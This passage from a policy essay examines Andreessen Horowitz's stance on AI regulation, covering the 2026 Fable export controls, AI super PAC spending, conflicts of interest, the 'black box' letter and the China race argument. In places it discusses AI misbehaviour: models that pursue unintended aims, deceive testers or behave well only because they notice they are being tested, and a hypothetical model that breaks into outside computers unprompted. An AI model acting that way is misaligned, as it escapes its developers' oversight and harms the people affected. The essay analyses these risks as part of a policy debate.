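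Guests on The Cognitive Revolution pieced together how this happened. Outside researchers had planted vulnerabilities in computer code, asked Fable to fix them, and described the result as a way around the model's safeguards. An engineer truthfully answered yes on a mandatory form for reporting such bypasses. A reviewer without technical training became alarmed, and the matter reached the White House. Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the model, and when it refused, they imposed the controls the same day. Mowshowitz thought the researchers had shown only what older models already did without anyone objecting. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham, doubted the government had the authority, because the export statute does not cover services and Congress had not passed a bill meant to close that gap.

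Federal vetting of new models developed around the same time. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, later interpreted the Fable order as the first use of a 30-day review under an executive order on cybersecurity. In July, Altman said OpenAI had made many changes during talks with the administration before going ahead with a release, but he did not specify them (Smillie, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*, 2026). By September, he was calling the government's voluntary review of OpenAI's next model, Astra, a "productive process" (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026).

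In Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (June 29, 2026), Mike Masnick argued that the founders had wanted access to power all along and that policy was a pretext. His evidence is their July 2024 episode, in which they complained that Biden and the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission would not meet them, and spoke warmly of a three-hour dinner with Trump. Andreessen said in the episode that they had "discussed all these topics and confirmed all this" with Trump, referring to Trump's promise to repeal Biden's AI order. Masnick found it absurd to rely on that assurance, given Trump's long record of broken promises.

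This is a weak account of motive, since Andreessen had published his case against AI regulation in June 2023, almost a year before the Washington meetings, and Trump did repeal the order. The argument about consequences is better. SB 1047 had written thresholds, a stated standard of care and courts to settle disputes, whereas the Fable order had a 90-minute deadline and a doubtful legal basis. Sacks had warned that approval systems reward companies with good government affairs teams, a description that fits the informal system of 2026 fairly well. Hammond said of this administration that companies that refuse to talk to it "will be not invited to the party."

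But the founders' opposition to SB 1047 did not cause any of this. A California statute could not have bound the federal government, and SB 53, which was already law, did not prevent the order. Only Congress could have limited the administration's actions. Critics can fairly say that the founders helped elect this administration and fought binding rules on model development, which left its officials to improvise.

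Judging by their public position, the founders ought to object to the June measures as strongly as Masnick does. On July 16, a month after the order, Horowitz, Andreessen and colleagues (2026) republished the Sacks conversation as *Replay 2025*. In it Sacks says that making companies "go to Washington to get permission before you release a new model" would be a disaster for Silicon Valley.

### What a16z owns

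Critics say that a16z presents itself as the voice of small companies while some of its investments and connections are with large ones. The facts are mostly undisputed. In *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy*, Birnbaum and Seddiq (2026) put the firm's assets at $90 billion and describe it as a key adviser to White House officials and Republican congressional aides on AI. TechCrunch lists xAI, Mistral and Character.AI among its investments, and the firm also owns part of OpenAI. In the 2025 conversation, one of the a16z speakers said the firm was "very aggressively investing in new model companies." Andreessen has long sat on the board of Meta, one of the companies that opposed SB 1047.

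These interests conflict. Rules on model development would raise costs at companies a16z partly owns, including OpenAI and xAI. But a government-made cartel would protect those two companies, so an investor who cared only about those stakes might welcome one. xAI supported SB 1047, while a16z campaigned against the bill. The firm's large portfolio of young companies, many of which build on other people's models, explains its position better than any single holding.

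In July 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz named Microsoft as one of the few companies that federal rules on computing power would favor. By November 1 they were signing a joint statement on AI policy with Microsoft's leaders, which they used as the starting point for their election-day episode. This alliance is hard to reconcile with their picture of Big Tech seeking rules against startups, but it doesn't contradict Andreessen's stated position that large companies should be free to build as long as the government doesn't protect them from competitors.

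The clearest failure of disclosure concerns Fei-Fei Li's Fortune article against SB 1047, which Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress cited as the view of an academic authority. According to a passage Alexander quotes, neither Fortune nor the politicians mentioned her billion-dollar AI startup, which a16z had backed. Newsom named her first among his new AI advisers on the day he vetoed the bill. The Free Press handled a similar situation properly by disclosing, in its introduction to Weiss's interview with Andreessen, that he and his wife had been small early investors in the publication.

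A speaker's financial interest in being believed is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. a16z had the same interest when it falsely said developers must prove their models "can't possibly" do harm and when it correctly said the fine-tuning clause, as then written, could apply to smaller companies. Likewise, Li's stake in an a16z-backed company was a reason for readers to check the bill's shutdown clause, where they would have found a real ambiguity and also a good answer to it.

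The safety side also has financial interests. Anthropic sells models in competition with OpenAI and Google, and rules that match its existing practices would cost it less than its rivals. Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety, held shares in an AI company while his organization was promoting SB 1047. Alexander writes that Hendrycks gave up about $20 million in equity after critics called it a conflict of interest. Giving up the shares removed a reason to suspect his motives but didn't change the merits of the bill.

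### Leading the Future and the Bores race

Both sides spent money on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites election filings showing that Andreessen and Horowitz each gave the PAC $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors.

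The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) puts Anthropic's gifts to its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, at $40 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million of his own to the network. The restriction matters legally, but Anthropic still has a commercial stake in the rules that Public First promotes. The group's claims need the same checking as a16z's.

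The two networks spent most heavily on the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety bill. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) cites filings showing that Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him. Sledge counts $21.3 million in federal records for both networks together, which leaves about $13 million for Public First's side. Stan gives a rounder figure of $15 million. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so Leading the Future did not gain an ally from Bores's defeat. Since the other side outspent Leading the Future, the result is poor evidence that its money decided the race.

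By October the super PAC was struggling. Hashim and Irwin reported that it had received no new donations in the previous quarter, that Brockman had withdrawn a further $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and that the investor Ron Conway regretted donating.

Published totals for the whole campaign vary because they count different things. Gage uses federal filings of independent expenditures, which are money groups spend on races without coordinating with candidates. Through November 6, these came to $27.9 million for Leading the Future's side and $44.4 million for groups that want stricter rules, including populist ones with no link to Anthropic. The $250 million in White (2026), *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, includes the cryptocurrency industry's much larger spending. Even for the South Carolina Senate race alone, the filings show $3.2 million from Leading the Future's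 network, while press reports gave $4.8 million.

Gage found that in November the network lost all three competitive general-election races it had picked, and that nearly all its wins came in safe seats. Public First's Democrats won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and is going to Congress, but its Republicans mostly lost. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that day, so party probably mattered more than AI money on either side. Leading the Future, which still had over $20 million, called its work "a multi-cycle effort" and said that "2028 will show who actually cares."

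## AI risk and the race with China as reasons not to regulate

The founders argue that regulating AI development would do more harm than good. Andreessen thinks the catastrophe that safety rules aim to prevent is imaginary, so the rules would achieve little, and that any American delay would do great harm by helping China. His critics dispute both claims.

### Whether a program can have goals

In his 2023 essay, Andreessen dismisses the risk of extinction from AI, arguing that math and code have no goals and that AI will no more come alive than a toaster will.

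Safety researchers worry about misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its developers did not intend. They don't claim that software comes alive. A chess program has no desires in the human sense, but it reliably selects moves that help trap its opponent's king. Developers run an automatic procedure that adjusts billions of numbers in a modern model until its outputs score well on some measure, rather than writing its behavior line by line. The resulting behavior can include strategies that nobody foresaw.

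Andreessen doesn't treat "it is math" as a limit on what AI can do. He forecasts that every child will have an "infinitely compassionate" AI tutor, and *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a rejoinder from another venture capital firm, Point Nine, quotes that forecast and agrees with it. If code can behave compassionately without being alive, it can presumably behave harmfully too.

Dwarkesh Patel also agreed with much of the essay, including its claims that technology has made life far better, that people exaggerate the dangers of AI misinformation and inequality, that careless regulation often backfires, and that it would be bad if China overtook the United States. But he argued that people can't necessarily control a technology just because they build and own it. The engineers who built Chernobyl did not want a meltdown, he pointed out, and AI is "potentially more powerful than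 any human."

Patel also complained that Andreessen called worried people cultists and questioned their motives without explaining why a trained system would have the aims its developers intended. The text supports this. Andreessen writes that attacking people's motives is not enough, but a few paragraphs later he says he will "question their motives as well," and suggests that some AI builders exaggerate the danger to make their work seem important.

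Andreessen asks one good question, which is what would prove the warnings wrong. Developers can test whether a model deceives people or evades its limits, so the warnings are at least partly testable. But the tests are imperfect, because a model's good behavior provides little reassurance if it behaves well because it has noticed the test. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies models' inner workings, discussed Anthropic's research on one Claude model's ability to recognize that it was being tested, which is called "evaluation awareness."

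### The "black box" letter

Developers could settle much of this argument if they could read a model's aims from its internal numbers. Safety advocates often call AI models a "black box" because nobody can trace the logic behind their conclusions. In a November 2023 letter to President Biden, a16z asserted that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue," and said this ensured the integrity of open-source models. Andreessen and Horowitz signed the letter, along with Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and others.

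The firm made the same claim to the British Parliament, and its general partner Martin Casado made it at a bipartisan forum of the US Senate. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, recount the episode in an online supplement to their book, *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*

The letter did not identify the advancements, and no such breakthrough had occurred. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can see every number in it without knowing what the numbers do. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast today's models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could have explained what each number in it meant.

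They also describe one of the field's better results, from December 2024, a year after the letter. Researchers at the Transluce lab investigated why a small Llama model treated 9.11 as larger than 9.9. They found strong internal activity associated with the September 11 attacks, calendar dates and Bible verses. When they suppressed the activity for dates and verses, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the work but noted that finding the same mistake in a five-line program would have been trivial.

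Lovely reports that Nanda called a16z's claim "massively against the scientific consensus." Casado, a partner at the firm, admitted when pressed that it was untrue, though the firm's partners have not conceded most of the other disputed claims. Carmack said he had not proofread the statement he signed. He called the claim "clearly incorrect" but added, "I don't care much about that issue." Months after his retraction, Casado still had the claim pinned to his Twitter profile. Yudkowsky and Soares knew of no attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government.

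Yudkowsky and Soares guess that research into models' inner workings has made at most one-fiftieth of the progress needed for AI's hardest problems. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described his team's move to "a more pragmatic vision" of this research.

### Casado's case for evidence

Casado's argument about regulation doesn't depend on the letter. In *Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst* (2024), he asked policymakers to act on evidence of marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people can already do without it. Suppose 100 people could carry out an attack using search engines and textbooks, and a new model raises the number to 103. The marginal risk comes from the three additional people, and a law restricting the model wouldn't stop the other 100. If the model raised the number to 300, the case for a new rule would be much stronger.

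Regulation also has drawbacks to weigh against that risk. In its notes to a January 2026 episode with Casado, a16z argues that uncertainty about future rules already discourages open-source releases and pushes young researchers toward Chinese open models.

The principle is sound, but it leaves open what governments should do while evidence is scarce. Amodei argued in an April 2025 essay that evidence is scarce partly because models are opaque. Researchers can't read a model's thoughts, so they can't catch it "red-handed". Developers also hold most of the existing evidence, and outsiders can't measure the marginal risk of a model they have never seen. Evidence-based policy would therefore need developers to disclose their test results. But a16z has opposed many disclosure rules, including those that apply above a threshold of computing power, arguing that they burden startups without protecting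 anyone.

On a September 2025 podcast, a16z host Erik Torenberg said that terrorists and criminals were not getting enormous help from AI and that such help seemed "very far away." He then asked whether a breakthrough in the next few years could change the firm's position. Matt Perault called that conceivable and cited Casado's principle that policy should respond once AI adds to a risk. The firm's approach therefore depends on someone noticing the added risk early, which is hard without developers' test results.

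### Regulating use instead of development

The firm would instead punish people who use AI to do harm. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, compares an AI model to a hammer. The law punishes someone who attacks a person with a hammer, but it has no special rules for how companies make hammers.

The rule works best for fraud. If a criminal uses a model to imitate a grandchild's voice and empty a pensioner's bank account, the fraud is illegal no matter how the developer trained the model. Prosecutors may need technical training and more resources, as Perault says, but they don't need a new law on AI development.

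Discrimination is another example. Colorado passed a law that requires companies to decide whether their use of AI is high-risk and, if so, to assess its effects. In Perault and McCune's *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* (2025), the podcast on which Torenberg made his remark, Perault preferred a rival proposal that simply confirmed that using AI to break the state's anti-discrimination law is illegal. A startup without a lawyer could understand that rule, which targets the harm directly.

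Perault complained on the same podcast that people hear "regulate use, do not regulate development" as "do not regulate." He said they forget the first half, which includes enforcing consumer protection, civil rights and criminal law. Collin McCune, the firm's head of government affairs, could not think of any area in which a16z wanted no regulation. Perault's complaint is fair, but most of the conduct he listed is already illegal, so regulating use would mainly mean better enforcement. He also said the federal government should "lead regulation of development," which the slogan seems to rule out. The firm evidently accepts some regulation of development, at least when Congress makes the rules instead of the states.

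The police may not be able to reach any user in time to prevent the harms that most worry safety advocates. For example, a foreign intelligence service might steal a model that can help design biological weapons. The theft would be a crime, but the thieves would be abroad, prosecutors couldn't recover the copies, and the developer whose poor security let them in might have broken no law. SB 1047 would have required developers to put protections against theft in place before training their largest models. Anyone who wants America to stay ahead of China has a reason to support that requirement.

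A model could also do damage before its release. Suppose a company uses a new model internally to write software, and the model breaks into outside computers without anyone telling it to. No customer has misused the model, and there is no obvious person to prosecute. The victims could sue the company for negligence, but the threat of a lawsuit deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. A company worth $1 billion that causes $50 billion of damage can lose at most 2 percent of that amount. Startups are more likely than Google to cause more damage than they can pay for, so lawsuits are least likely to deter the companies a16z most wants to spare from rules on development.

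Perault accepts that existing law is "probably not where we end," but he objects to trying to prevent harm in advance, which he likens to the government predicting who will commit a crime and acting against them first. The comparison is poor because testing a product is not surveillance of a person. Governments already test drugs and certify aircraft before anyone gets hurt. His other objection, that assessments and audits might not prevent the harm, is harder to dismiss. The firm's policy newsletter adds that criminals could get similar models from other countries. A speaker quoted by a16z says, "Bad guys don't tend to follow rules."

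### What the China argument assumes

Mollman (2023) reported in Fortune that Andreessen had found conversations about AI policy in Washington go differently once someone brings up China. Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025), in *The State of American AI Policy*, also credit China's rapid progress with helping to turn American policy from "pause AI" to winning a race. For the race to be a good reason to reject a safety rule, four claims have to hold:

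1. Chinese companies are close behind American ones.
2. The rule would slow American companies appreciably.
3. A lead in AI brings lasting power.
4. Unsafe AI is a smaller danger than Chinese dominance.

As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the strongest American models by some months. Chinese companies got this close even though their government makes them register public chatbots and pass a security assessment. Those rules are largely about political content, but they are still a burden.

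How much a safety rule would slow American companies depends on the rule. In July 2023, seven large developers promised the White House that they would test their models before release, so the biggest laboratories had already agreed to much of the testing in SB 1047. The bill would have added paperwork, audits and legal risk. It would also have stopped a company from skipping its tests when a rival was about to release something better, which is when a voluntary promise is least reliable. Perault answers that the seven companies negotiated their commitments without any startups present, which is a good reason to exempt startups from testing duties, but not the largest companies. Regulation is also only one source of delay. In Andreessen and Girishankar's *Beyond P(doom)* (2026), Andreessen named infrastructure as another barrier to American progress.

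Open-weight models complicate the claim about lasting power. Chinese developers can download an American open model on the day it comes out, so a16z's support for open releases gives away part of the lead it wants to protect. The firm replies that China has strong models anyway. On the 2025 podcast, Torenberg cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof, and McCune agreed. McCune also argued that open models by definition have "no walls around" them, so a ban on exporting them could amount to a ban on releasing them. McCune added that if Americans lock down their products, the rest of the world will use Chinese ones.

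These are reasonable arguments for open models, but winning now means having the most users instead of the best technology. An American company can win users abroad with a model it has tested. And if Chinese companies can catch up within months, being ahead doesn't bring lasting power. A lead could last if AI sped up AI research so much that the leader pulled away, but that is also when safety researchers most fear losing control of AI.

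Chip export controls may matter more than any of this. They limit how much computing power Chinese developers can use without requiring American developers to test anything, although they also reduce American chipmakers' sales and encourage China to build its own chips. McCune said a16z had spent most of its time on model regulation, not export controls, and noted that many people thought Biden's global chip rule too restrictive. He supported the aim of limiting American investment in Chinese companies but worried that such measures could inadvertently stop exports of open models. These priorities are surprising for a firm whose co-founder calls Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI.

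Whether unsafe AI is the smaller danger depends on the earlier dispute about goals. Andreessen's fear of the Chinese Communist Party makes sense if AI always does what its owners want, because the main question is then who owns it. But if developers can't reliably control AI, an American company that builds advanced AI first may only be the first to lose control of it. Patel argued that much of the harm from China building advanced AI first would come from China probably neglecting alignment. Giving that as a reason to race means accepting that misalignment is dangerous.

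The China argument is strongest against proposals to slow down deliberately. If Chinese companies were six months behind and did not slow down too, a 90-day American pause would halve the lead.
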